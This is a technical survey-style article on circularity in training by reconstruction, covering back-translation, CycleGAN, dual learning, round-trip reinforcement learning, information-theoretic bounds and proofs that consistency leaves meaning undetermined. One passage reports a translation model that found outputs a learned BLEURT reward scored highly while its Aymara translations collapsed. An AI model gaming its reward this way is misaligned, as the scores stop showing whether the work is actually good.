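# Circularity when a model's own reconstructions define its training target

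## How a model is trained on its own reconstructions

Training by reconstruction is a family of machine learning methods in which one model turns an input into something else and a second model turns the result back. Training adjusts the models based on the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The family includes autoencoders, which turn data into numerical codes, and several ways of training computers to translate, restyle photographs and describe molecules. The two models are often a single network run in two directions, or two networks trained together.

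The method began with human translators, who check a translation by translating it back into the original language, as Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) note in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. Its main advantage for training is that it doesn't need paired examples, which are often scarce. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, point out that thousands of languages have little translated text, while text in a single language is much easier to find. Similarly, chemistry has large databases of molecules but few written descriptions of them. The drawback is that the training doesn't directly check whether the intermediate output, such as the translation, is correct.

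### The loop and where it closes

Call the input x. A forward map F turns x into an intermediate y, and a backward map G turns y into a guess at x. The reconstruction loss measures how far G(F(x)) is from x, and training adjusts the parameters (the numbers inside the models) so as to lower it. With text, G assigns a probability to every possible sentence, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the original:

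L(F, G) = the average, over real inputs x and over the y that F produces from them, of −log G(x | y)

The loss is 0.69 when G gives the original a probability of 50%, 4.6 when the probability is 1%, and zero when it is 100%. In *Dual Reconstruction*, Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2020) add the same expression for the opposite direction and treat two popular ways of training translation models as approximations to the sum.

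Suppose x is "The cat sleeps" and F should translate it into French. In ordinary supervised training, somebody supplies "Le chat dort" and the loss compares F's output with it. In the loop, F produces the only French there is, G translates it back, and the loss compares G's English with x. The English target is real data, but the French affects the loss only through G's translation of it. If G recovers "The cat sleeps" from "Le chien dort" (the dog sleeps), or from gibberish, the loss is as low as if the French had been right. Attia and Fikri, who use one multilingual model to translate from English into languages such as Wolof and back, reward only the returned English and acknowledge that the text in between could be nonsense. The reward can't detect this, so they scored the translations with separate language models for each target language. After training, the translations scored as more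 fluent in five of the six languages.

Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, describe a "closed feedback loop", in which a model learns from labels that it or a closely related model generated. This is broadly right, but in the reconstruction step only the input of each training pair is synthetic, and the target is real. Which half is synthetic can affect the results. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, tried both arrangements on a chemistry model that generates molecules from written descriptions. Its rate of exact matches fell from 54.6 to 49.1 per cent when its own molecules were the targets, but held at 54.8 per cent when the targets were real and the descriptions were synthetic. On the opposite task, describing a given molecule, both arrangements helped by about the same amount.

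### One sentence through four versions

A backward map that scores F's output can stay fixed while F learns (frozen) or change along with F (co-trained). The methods also differ in what F receives from the loss. Some provide a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, while others provide only a reward or nothing.

| Version | What y is | What a training step updates | What reaches F | Status of G |
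|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | A list of numbers | F and G | Gradient | Co-trained |
| Back-translation | A sentence | G only, until the roles swap | Nothing | The learner, not a scorer |
| Cycle consistency | An item from the other domain | F and G | Gradient, if y can vary smoothly | Co-trained |
| Inverse-model reward | A candidate output | F, sometimes G as well | One number per candidate | Frozen or co-trained |

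In an autoencoder, F (the encoder) turns "The cat sleeps" into perhaps a few hundred numbers, and G (the decoder) turns the numbers back into words. Because the numbers can change by tiny amounts, the gradient can pass from the loss back through G and into F, and each step adjusts both. There is no correct list of numbers for the sentence. People want the numbers to be useful for something else, but the loss contains no term for that. A common variant damages the input first. In *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018) drop and swap some of the words, so the encoder might receive "sleeps The" while the target remains the full sentence.

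Back-translation replaces the autoencoder's code with a real language. *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation* (Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla, 2024) describes it as an autoencoder of one language with the other language as its hidden space. F now has to pick words, so a tiny change in its parameters either leaves "Le chat dort" exactly as it was or replaces a whole word, which gives no usable gradient for training F. Back-translation avoids this problem because it does not correct F. F might translate "The cat sleeps" into the ungrammatical "Le chat dormir". That French becomes the input of a training pair, the real English becomes its target, and G learns from the pair by ordinary supervised training.

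In the original method, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch described in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015), F was already trained on human translations. To train an English-to-German translator, they used F to translate 3.6 million real German sentences into English, then mixed the resulting pairs with about 4.2 million human-translated ones. Nothing the new translator learned went back into F, so strictly speaking there was no loop yet. Cotterell and Kreutzer showed in *Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep* (2018) that this method amounts to a single iteration of wake-sleep, an older algorithm that alternately trains a model that generates data and a model that infers hidden causes. They then closed the loop by running further iterations, retraining each translator on the other's latest output.

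Lample and colleagues alternate continually between training the two models and use no translated sentence pairs. They don't pass the gradient back through the model that generated the data, partly for simplicity and partly because passing it back brought no improvement. So even in the closed loop, F is not corrected when G fails to recover the original sentence from F's translation. F improves only when it is trained to reconstruct real French sentences from G's translations. This pushes its output towards genuine French sentences, though not necessarily the right ones.

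Cycle consistency is the requirement that the round trip work from both ends: G(F(x)) = x and F(G(y)) = y. "The cat sleeps" has to survive a trip through French, and an unrelated French sentence such as "Il pleut" has to survive a trip through English. Zhu and colleagues built their version, CycleGAN, for images, turning horses into zebras and photographs into Monets. Pixels vary smoothly, so the gradient passes through both maps and every step adjusts both. With the letters exchanged to match the notation here (they call the forward map G), their cycle loss is

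the average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ plus the average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels. To this they add distribution matching, the requirement that the generated images, taken together, look like real images from the target collection. Two further networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G train against them. Zhu and colleagues observe that the whole arrangement amounts to two autoencoders, each with pictures from the other collection as its code. For sentences, where word choice blocks the gradient, alternating back-translation in both directions is the usual stand-in.

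The fourth version uses G to score F's outputs. The inverse-model score of a candidate y is G(x | y), the probability that G assigns to the original input x given y. Suppose F produces "Le chat dort", "Le chat" and "Le chien dort" for the sleeping cat, and G gives the English original probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.01. The logarithms are −0.5, −2.3 and −4.6, with an average of about −2.5. Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more probable, then raises the odds of "Le chat dort", lowers those of "Le chien dort" and leaves "Le chat" roughly where it was. Because F receives only one number for each candidate, no gradient has to pass through the words.

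Kong and colleagues train their chemistry models this way, with a bonus for correctly formatted output. They start with two copies of the same model, updating the one that plays F and freezing the one that plays G, because a reward that shifts during training can destabilise it. The grader is therefore an earlier version of the model being trained. In their longer runs, the copies swap roles and both restart from the newly trained parameters, so the grader is fixed within each phase but carries over the training from earlier phases.

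When a grader is trained alongside the model it grades, both can change in the same step. In dual learning, described by Xia, He and colleagues in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016), F is rewarded partly by log G(x | y), while an ordinary gradient adjusts G to make x more probable given the same y. *Dual Learning* (2020), a later theoretical study, identifies this joint training as a major difference from back-translation, which holds one of the two models fixed. The two maps in a natural language autoencoder, which turn a language model's internal activations into text and back, are also trained together, as in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

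### Fixed points and minima

To see what can go wrong, suppose English consists of three equally common sentences, "The cat sleeps", "The dog sleeps" and "It rains", and French consists of their translations.

A fixed point is a pair of maps that further training leaves unchanged. The accurate pair is a fixed point because G already turns "Le chat dort" into "The cat sleeps" with certainty, so the loss is zero and there is nothing to correct.

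A degenerate fixed point is a useless pair of models that training also leaves unchanged. Suppose F's French output is unrelated to its English input, and G's English output is unrelated to its French input. G's training data then pairs each French sentence equally often with all three English sentences, so G's best option is to give each English sentence a probability of one third. F's training data is just as uninformative, so training F doesn't help. The loss stays at log 3, or about 1.1, when it could be zero. Aharon and colleagues saw a similar failure, constant output, when they applied back-translation to a model with little initial ability to translate. Similarly, Sennrich and colleagues had found in 2015 that their network "unlearned" its dependence on the source when too many training pairs had an empty source side. Passing a gradient to F would not help at such a point either,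 because G gives the original sentence the same probability whatever y is, so small changes in F don't change the loss.

A degenerate minimum is a degenerate fixed point with a loss as low as that of the correct solution. Suppose F translates the cat sentence as "Le chien dort" and the dog sentence as "Le chat dort", and G reverses this. Every sentence comes back intact, so the loss is zero. Three sentences allow six one-to-one assignments, all with zero loss, but only one is correct. Guerin and colleagues state that any two maps that invert each other fully satisfy the back-translation term, including maps that shuffle the sentences of the target language and maps whose output lies outside it.

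Whether a fixed point is also a minimum depends on the objective. Copying, where F returns the English unchanged, has zero reconstruction loss, so it is a degenerate minimum when that loss is the whole objective. If the objective also penalizes output that is not French, copying has a higher loss than the correct solution. Swapping cat and dog still has the same loss as the correct solution, because its output is valid French and, in the toy language, also has the right frequencies.

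The two problems have different remedies. Training gets stuck on maps that ignore their inputs because it moves in small steps from its starting point. An exhaustive search over pairs of maps would reject them, and a better starting point or a different mix of training data may be enough to avoid them. A degenerate minimum remains even with perfect optimisation. In the toy language, neither more text of the same kind nor a larger network will remove the exchange of cat and dog. Whoever trains the model can supply an anchor, which is information from outside the loop that ties some inputs to their correct intermediates. A single translated sentence about a cat would be enough here. Without an anchor, they have to trust that training tends to settle on the correct solution for reasons the loss does not capture.

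### Three views of the loop

One view is that round trips carry information, because G can recover x only from a y that preserves whatever distinguishes x from other inputs. A more sceptical view is that consistency doesn't determine what the intermediates mean, since any reversible relabelling of them allows equally accurate reconstruction. Others hold that loops work when something outside them fixes that meaning, such as paired examples or a warm start (supervised training on examples of the desired intermediate before training on the reconstruction objective begins).

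The disagreement is partly about how many useless solutions exist. The toy languages have five degenerate minima because their sentences are equally common and otherwise unrelated, whereas sentences in real languages vary in frequency and are related in other ways. The disagreement is also about whether training reaches the useless solutions that do exist. Guerin and colleagues show that back-translation should not work in general, call its practical success puzzling, and look for the explanation in similarities between natural languages. Finally, the disagreement is about whether the reconstruction score measures what people want. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users of natural language autoencoders commonly read a high score as evidence that an explanation is faithful, although the training objective does not require it to be.

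## The case that round trips carry real information

G may still be able to reconstruct the original from a wrong translation, but it usually can't if the translation leaves something out, because it has to guess what is missing. Information theory describes exactly what the reconstruction loss measures.

### What a low loss guarantees

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about which input x occurred before anyone sees y. With four equally likely sentences, it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the sentence. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing y. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits that the intermediate y provides about the original x.

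Calculating H(X|Y) requires the true probability p(x|y) of each original given the intermediate, and for anything as complicated as language nobody has it. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, get around this by substituting a model q(x|y), which can be any model at all. In the loop, G plays this part. Their derivation starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative:

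Σₓ p(x|y) log p(x|y) − Σₓ p(x|y) log q(x|y) ≥ 0

Averaging over y turns the first sum into −H(X|Y) and the second into E[log q(x|y)], the average log-probability that the model gives to the true original. So −H(X|Y) is at least E[log q(x|y)], and adding H(X) to both sides gives the bound:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)]

The last term is the reconstruction loss with its sign reversed. Training can't change H(X), which depends only on the data, so every reduction in the loss raises the guaranteed minimum by the same amount.

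This example uses four equally likely sentences: "The cat sleeps", "The dog sleeps", "It rains" and "It snows". The table gives results in bits (base-2 logarithms) and assumes that G makes the best possible use of the French.

| What F produces | G's probability for the original | Average log | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Il pleut" for everything | 1/4 | −2 | 0 bits |
| "L'animal dort" for cat and dog, "Il fait mauvais" for rain and snow | 1/2 | −1 | 1 bit |
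| A different, correct sentence for each | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

If G is poor, the bound is too low. Suppose F translates all four sentences correctly, but G gives each original a probability of only one half. The bound is then 1 bit, although the French carries 2. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show that the shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true p(x|y) and the model's version, which is zero when the two agree.

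G's average score can't overstate how much information F's output carries, however G was trained, even if it was trained alongside F. This is the best reply to the charge of circularity. The score of a G trained with F may be a poor measure of the quality of the French, but G can't recover information that isn't there. This limit applies only to the average, though. If G answers "The cat sleeps" to everything, the cat sentence gets a perfect score whatever the French says, while the other three sentences get a probability of zero.

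The bound is also only a minimum, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the information has increased. Suppose F starts with four correct translations and an untrained G gives every original a probability of one quarter. The loss is 2 bits and the bound is 0. If training ends with the pair-merging F and a competent G, the loss falls to 1 bit and the bound rises to 1, but the French now carries 1 bit instead of 2. Another limitation is that H(X) is usually unknown for real text. Poole and colleagues note that one can still compare how much information different intermediates carry about the same data, since H(X) is the same for all of them.

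Barber and Agakov turn the bound into a training procedure. They alternate between adjusting the encoder and adjusting the decoder to raise the bound, holding the other fixed each time. In one test, they encoded 30 images of the digits 1 and 8, each with 196 pixels, using seven units that switch on or off at random with probabilities that depend on the image. The decoder used 50 samples of the units and reproduced details such as the larger bottom loop of one 8, although nobody had specified what any unit should represent. They also show that squared error, the familiar autoencoder loss, is a special case of the bound in which the decoder's guesses all have the same fixed spread.

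### Why back-translation helped

The practical evidence starts with back-translation, which pairs real sentences in the target language with machine translations of them. When Sennrich and colleagues added these synthetic pairs to human-translated ones, their English-to-German translator improved from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU on a 2015 news test. (BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.) Another week of training on the human pairs alone brought no improvement. Adding real German sentences with an empty English side reached only 23.2. Both methods supplied extra German of the same kind, so most of the difference must come from the machine-translated English, which carries a good deal of information about the German even when it is clumsy.

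Even clumsy back-translations can be useful training data. Sennrich and colleagues compared two German-to-English systems as sources of synthetic English, one scoring 22.3 BLEU and the other 28.3. The English-to-German translators trained on their output, each an ensemble of four models, scored 26.0 and 26.6, against 23.6 without synthetic data. The six-point gap between the back-translators shrank to 0.6, probably because people had written the German targets. In self-training, by contrast, a model's own outputs become its targets, which Sennrich and colleagues expected to be less robust to noise.

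Part of the gain has little to do with information passing through the loop. The extra German was news text, and it helped more on news (2.9 points) than on TED talks (1.2). Back-translation also reduced overfitting. In Turkish-to-English, where human pairs were scarce, back-translating the English half of the existing pairs added 1.7 points without any new text. Fluency improved too. When the system assembled German words from fragments, the share of those absent from the human pairs that were natural German rose from 74.9 to 82.5 per cent. But the empty-input system reached 84.6 per cent and its BLEU score barely moved, so fluency can't explain why synthetic English worked so much better than no English.

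The back-translator had learned from human translations, so these experiments show that machine-made inputs can carry useful information once those translations have established what the words mean.

### Back-translation as a way of filling in missing data

A single pass of back-translation is easy to justify as extra data, but repeating it looks more circular because each translator learns from the other's latest output. In *Joint Training for Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) interpret the repeated process as expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. EM uses the current model to estimate the missing part, refits the model to the completed data, and repeats.

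Here the missing part is the translation. For a real English sentence x whose French counterpart y nobody has recorded, the probability of x is a sum over every possible y. That sum is too large to compute, but it has a lower bound. With the letters exchanged to match the notation here, it is

log p(x) ≥ Σ_y F(y|x) log G(x|y) − KL(F(y|x) ‖ p(y))

where p(y) is how common each French sentence is. The first term is the reconstruction loss for x with its sign reversed. The second doesn't involve G, so G's training can ignore it. In the E-step, F translates the English sentences. In the M-step, G learns to recover them from F's translations, with more weight on translations that F considers probable. The same then happens in the opposite direction. Ordinary back-translation is the special case that keeps only F's best translation and gives it full weight.

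Zhang and colleagues started with 2.6 million human-translated sentence pairs and added 8 million unpaired sentences in each language. Their Chinese-to-English system averaged 39.7 BLEU, compared with 35.0 when trained on the pairs alone. Two other methods of using unpaired text, including back-translation, reached 37.8 and 38.6.

Textbook EM never lowers the probability of the data, but it needs the exact distribution over the missing part, and F supplies only an approximation. Cotterell and Kreutzer therefore prefer the comparison with wake-sleep, which trains the approximation as well. In the wake phase, the approximating translator fills in sources for real target sentences, and the main translator learns from the pairs. In the sleep phase, the main translator translates real source sentences, and the approximating translator learns to recover the sources from those translations. Further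 rounds beat single-pass back-translation in all six of their comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.62 BLEU, with the largest gain in adapting a news translator to TED talks. However, three of the four systems tested on news scored lower after the third round than after the second.

Xu and colleagues point out that the EM reading doesn't rule out a translator that ignores its input and makes real text probable by memorising what sentences in the target language look like. They rewrite the reconstruction objective as the mutual information minus the entropy of the data minus a KL term, which is the gap in the earlier bound. They then prove that if the models are flexible enough and the mutual information is capped, the best pair of translators reaches the cap and produces output with the right overall distribution in both languages. A translator that ignores its input has zero mutual information, so it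 can't be the best solution.

### Dual learning

Unlike back-translation, dual learning also corrects F when G fails to recover the original. Xia and colleagues present it as a game between two agents who each understand only one language. The first agent sends an English message through F. The second agent receives the French output, judges whether it is a natural sentence, and sends it back through G. The first agent then compares the result with the original. The second agent can't tell whether the French translates the message correctly, because she never sees the English.

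For each English sentence x, a training step goes as follows. F produces its two most probable French translations. A French language model, which estimates how natural a sentence is, scores each one. This model learned from French text beforehand and stays fixed. G then supplies the reconstruction reward, log G(x|y). The total reward for a candidate is

r = α · log P_French(y) + (1 − α) · log G(x|y)

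with α = 0.005. The language model has very little influence at this setting. If one candidate's French log-probability is 20 units worse than another's, its reward falls by 0.1, whereas a 20-unit difference in reconstruction changes the reward by 19.9.

The two translators learn from the result in different ways:

- for F, the gradient is the average over candidates of r · ∇ log F(y|x), which shifts probability from badly rewarded translations towards better ones;
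- for G, it is the average of (1 − α) · ∇ log G(x|y), which is ordinary supervised training with F's French as the input and the real English as the target.

A French sentence then goes through the same steps with the roles reversed.

Xia and colleagues first trained both translators on human-translated sentence pairs, using either all 12 million or a random 10 per cent. When they began dual learning, they kept such pairs as half of each batch, then gradually replaced them all with unpaired text. The table gives the BLEU scores.

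| Training | English–French, all pairs | French–English, all pairs | English–French, 10% | French–English, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 29.92 | 27.49 | 25.32 | 22.27 |
| With back-translation | 30.40 | 27.66 | 25.63 | 23.24 |
| Dual learning | 32.06 | 29.78 | 28.73 | 27.50 |

With a tenth of the sentence pairs, dual learning raised the French-to-English score from 22.27 to 27.50, matching the baseline's 27.49 with all the pairs. For English to French, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the baseline trained on a tenth of the pairs and the baseline trained on all of them.

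*Dual Learning*, the later theoretical study, tries to explain why this works. Suppose F translates 70 per cent of sentences correctly, G is right on 80 per cent of what it receives from F, and their errors are independent. When both are wrong, there is a 5 per cent chance that the errors cancel and the original comes back anyway. Then 56 per cent of sentences make a correct round trip, 0.3 per cent return despite a wrong translation, and 43.7 per cent fail to return. If training repairs all of these failures, and the repairs divide between correct translations and cancelling errors in the same ratio, 56 to 0.3, F's accuracy rises to 99.5 per cent. Under these assumptions, *Dual Learning* shows that F improves whenever G's accuracy exceeds δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the chance of cancellation. In this example, that threshold is less than 5 per cent.

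The theorem's result depends mainly on the assumption about the ratio. Dual learning can't distinguish a correct repair from one that introduces a cancelling error, a limitation noted in the theorem's proof. The assumed ratio is plausible when both translators start out mostly right and make unrelated mistakes, but less plausible once two models have adjusted to each other over long training.

The 2016 results came from small recurrent networks, which leading translation systems no longer use. Microsoft later used dual learning at scale, together with the joint training of Zhang and colleagues, in a Chinese-to-English news system. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that bilingual judges rated its output on a par with professional translations. But the system also filtered its data, refined its translations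 in a second pass and combined several models, so the result provides little evidence about dual learning in particular.

Xu and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in 2020. They set α to zero and compared dual learning with a version of repeated back-translation that differed only in giving F no reward from G. From Turkish to English, starting from 15.6 BLEU, dual learning reached 17.5 and the version without the reward reached 17.6. A slower form of repeated back-translation, which retranslates the whole collection before each round, reached 19.4. Other language pairs showed much the same pattern, and in preliminary runs the original α of 0.005 gave results similar to those with α at zero. So nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the synthetic pairs rather than from G's score for F's translations.

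### Round trips and reinforcement learning in 2026

Attia and Fikri returned to the idea in January 2026 with much stronger starting models. They took two translation models from the No Language Left Behind (NLLB) project, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which already cover about 200 languages, and trained them on 6,000 English sentences. For each sentence, the model samples four translations, then four English back-translations of each. The reward is chrF++, which measures the overlap in short character sequences between the returned English and the original. Training compares each sample's score with the others in its group, so the reward has no effect when all the scores are the same. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. Attia and Fikri describe the training as applying to the translation back into English, but one network handles both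 directions, so the outward translations change too.

They then compared the outward translations with human references, again using chrF++. These are the scores for the smaller model:

| Language | Before | Back-translation | Round-trip training | Gain over "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 27.34 | 28.13 | 3.75 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.57 | 23.96 | 3.23 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 53.31 | 52.79 | 3.99 |
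| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.38 | 47.61 | 1.86 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 20.13 | 22.50 | 4.47 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 45.36 | 43.97 | 0.90 |

Round-trip training raises the smaller model's average from 33.5 to 36.5. (The paper prints 34.9 for the untrained model, which doesn't match its own rows.) Back-translation averages 36.2, and round-trip training scores higher in four of the six languages. With the larger model, round-trip training scores higher in three languages but is slightly behind on average, at 38.2 against 38.4. Round-trip training uses only English text, whereas back-translation requires text in the target language. The reward also did better here than Xu and colleagues' results would suggest. When Attia and Fikri trained the smaller model on the same round trips with an ordinary supervised loss, the average reached only 35.2.

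Some of their examples look as we would expect if round trips carry real information. One English sentence concerned the importance of something for a country "separated by only two nations" from the speaker's own. The larger model had translated it into a fluent Friulian sentence about a minister and national identity, from which no reader could recover the original. After training, the translation followed the source closely. Another translation improved only partially. The English was about keeping dog treats on hand, and the Friulian, glossed in English, went from "I always keep the houses handy" to having "the dogs' bells in my hand", which mentions the dogs but not the treats.

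The human references are the strongest evidence in the study, because they lie outside the loop. The separate fluency check is weaker, since a fluent sentence can still be wrong. Most of the changes in the translations' average log-probability were also small, at no more than 0.27 in every language except Dyula, where it rose by 1.09. The loop may not account for all of the gain, because NLLB had already learned to translate before the experiment. The English training sentences also came from the same collection as the test, so some of the gain may be adaptation to its subject matter, as it was for Sennrich and colleagues.

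The choice of reward mattered a great deal. Attia and Fikri also tried using BLEURT, a neural network that rates how similar two sentences are, to measure whether the round trip had preserved the English. The model quickly found outputs that BLEURT rated highly, while the quality of its Aymara translations collapsed. The information bound doesn't cover this case because it concerns the probability of recovering the exact original, and a model can raise its BLEURT rating without recovering anything.

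### Information in whatever form

Even when the score measures recovery, the bound doesn't determine the form of the intermediate. Poole and colleagues describe mutual information as "reparameterization-invariant", meaning that relabelling y reversibly doesn't change it. In the four-sentence example, F could swap the French words for "cat" and "dog" with each other, and the bound would still be 2 bits.

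The bound also doesn't distinguish meaning from wording. In Xia and colleagues' experiment with 10 per cent of the pairs, the BLEU score for English sentences translated into French and back rose by 20.6 points, from 28.3 to 48.9, while the scores for the translations themselves rose by 3.4 points in one direction and 5.2 in the other. One of their examples suggests a reason for some of the difference. Before dual learning, F translated "the majority of the growth" as "la plus grande partie de la croissance", which is good French but came back as "most of the growth". Afterwards, F produced "la majorité de la croissance", which came back with "the majority" intact. Both translations are correct, but the second receives a higher reward because it preserves the English wording.

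## The case that consistency leaves meaning undetermined

Sceptics of round-trip training base their case on swaps, such as exchanging "cat" and "dog", that lose no information and leave the reconstruction loss unchanged. Distribution matching rules out some of these swaps, but not all.

### Three words, six dictionaries

Suppose English has only the words "cat", "dog" and "fish", and French has only "chat", "chien" and "poisson". F is a dictionary that gives each English word a different French one, and G uses the same dictionary in reverse. Six such dictionaries are possible, and all of them give zero reconstruction loss, but only one is correct.

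Distribution matching also requires F's output to contain each French word as often as real French does. The table shows how often "chat", "chien" and "poisson", in that order, appear in each dictionary's output, assuming that every French word is exactly as common as its English counterpart.

| "cat", "dog", "fish" become | Output if the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Output if they are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
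|---|---|---|
| chat, chien, poisson | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (match) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (match) |
| chien, chat, poisson | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (match) |
| chat, poisson, chien | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| poisson, chien, chat | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| chien, poisson, chat | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| poisson, chat, chien | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

When all three frequencies differ, only the correct dictionary remains. When "cat" and "dog" are equally common, the dictionary that swaps them also remains. When all three words are equally common, all six dictionaries remain. With ten equally common words, 3,628,800 dictionaries would remain.

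Even the favourable case is fragile. With frequencies of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.2, exchanging "cat" and "dog" changes the output by only two percentage points, which is easy to miss in a small sample. The two bodies of text also have to cover the same subjects in the same proportions. If the English frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but the French comes from dog breeders, who write "chien" half the time and "chat" 30 per cent of the time, distribution matching rejects the correct dictionary and selects one that pairs "chien" with "cat" and "chat" with "dog".

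Zhu and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they designed CycleGAN. They noted that a large enough network could match the distribution of the target images while pairing them with the inputs at random, so they added the cycle loss to narrow the choice. This loss penalises maps that turn every horse into the same zebra, unless F hides the differences between horses in barely visible pixel patterns. But a random pairing can be perfectly reversible, in which case the cycle loss is zero.

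### Every automorphism gives another solution

An automorphism is a one-to-one rearrangement of the data that leaves its distribution unchanged. Swapping "cat" and "dog" is an automorphism of the three-word language when the two words are equally common. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proved that CycleGAN's perfect solutions differ only by such rearrangements.

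The CycleGAN loss adds up four quantities, none of which can be negative: a distribution mismatch and a round-trip error for each direction. If a pair (F, G) has zero loss, all four are therefore zero. Now take any automorphism φ of the input data, write φ⁻¹ for the rearrangement that undoes it, and define a new pair:

F′(x) = F(φ(x)) and G′(y) = φ⁻¹(G(y))

F′ rearranges the inputs before translating them, and G′ undoes the rearrangement after translating back. The new pair also has zero loss:

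1. φ(x) has the same distribution as x, so F′ produces the same distribution of outputs as F, which matches the real one.
2. G(y) has the distribution of real inputs, and φ⁻¹ leaves that distribution unchanged.
3. G′(F′(x)) = φ⁻¹(G(F(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.
4. F′(G′(y)) = F(φ(φ⁻¹(G(y)))) = F(G(y)) = y.

F never sends two different inputs to the same output, so F′ and F translate an input differently whenever φ changes it.

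Conversely, suppose (F, G) and (F₂, G₂) both have zero loss, and let φ(x) = G(F₂(x)). F₂ maps the input distribution to the output distribution, G maps it back, and both maps are invertible, so φ is an automorphism. Since F(G(y)) = y, it follows that F(φ(x)) = F(G(F₂(x))) = F₂(x). F₂ is therefore the same as applying φ and then F, and the same reasoning gives G₂(y) = φ⁻¹(G(y)).

The number of perfect solutions therefore equals the number of automorphisms, including the one that changes nothing. In the three-word language, that number is one, two or six, depending on the frequencies.

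### Reflections and rotations

A collection of separate items whose probabilities all differ has only the trivial automorphism. Moriakov and colleagues show that any continuous variation in the data creates infinitely many automorphisms, and photographs vary continuously in lighting and object size.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a normal distribution, or bell curve. If its mean is μ, the reflection that sends x to 2μ − x is an automorphism. Suppose the brightness of some images is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the correct translation makes every image 50 units brighter. An image of brightness 130 should become 180. The altered map first reflects 130 to 70 and then adds 50, which gives 120. Both maps are reversible, and both produce a bell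 curve with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. The maps agree on images of average brightness, but the altered map puts all the others on the wrong side of the average. A matched pair of images would expose the error here, and Shrestha and colleagues prove more generally that one pair is enough under certain conditions.

A lopsided distribution doesn't solve the problem, because one can rank images from any distribution by brightness and exchange the 90th percentile with the 10th, the 80th with the 20th, and so on. When two or more quantities vary, one can also rotate the distribution. In *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) use rotations to prove that CycleGAN's constraints have infinitely many solutions for any two continuous distributions. They convert the first distribution into a round Gaussian cloud, rotate the cloud by any angle,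 and convert the result into the second distribution.

Many automorphisms are smooth, which makes them easier for a neural network to learn than one that scatters images at random. Moriakov and colleagues assume that an invertible model can generate the images from Gaussian noise. Every rotation of the noise then gives a smooth automorphism of the images. They take the success of Glow, a model of this kind, as a sign that the assumption is reasonable for natural photographs.

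### A network that permuted digits

Moriakov and colleagues also tested whether training can reach one of these unwanted solutions. They trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into itself, drawing two random batches at each step and treating them as separate domains. The natural solution was to leave every digit unchanged. When they ran the outputs through a digit classifier, they found that the network instead tended to permute the digits in a particular way, for example by turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

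They suggest that a network can represent which digit an image shows separately from the handwriting style. Because the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, any permutation of them would then be close to an automorphism. Their network also lacked skip connections, which carry details of the input directly to later layers, and they suspect that architecture strongly affects how often such errors occur.

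Other methods share this problem with CycleGAN. Shrestha and colleagues show several existing methods turning an upright 7 into a different, rotated digit. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) addresses the same ambiguity in flow matching, a newer technique that gradually moves one distribution onto another.

### What an identity loss fixes

An identity loss is a common addition to CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues suggested to prevent unwanted changes of tint. In the form that Moriakov and colleagues analyse, it penalises each map for changing its input. The loss is the sum of the averages of ‖F(x) − x‖ and ‖G(y) − y‖, multiplied by a chosen weight. It would favour the correct solution to the MNIST task, which is to leave every image unchanged.

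Penalizing a map for how much it changes each image helps much less when the two collections differ. In the brightness example, the correct map changes every image by 50 units and the reflected map changes them by 51.2 on average, so the penalties are almost the same. If both collections had an average brightness of 100, the correct map would change nothing, while the reflected map would change images by 23.9 units on average.

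Moriakov and colleagues prove a general limit. For an automorphism φ that preserves distances, such as a mirror image, altering a solution by φ raises the total loss by at most

2 × (identity weight) × (average distance between φ(x) and x)

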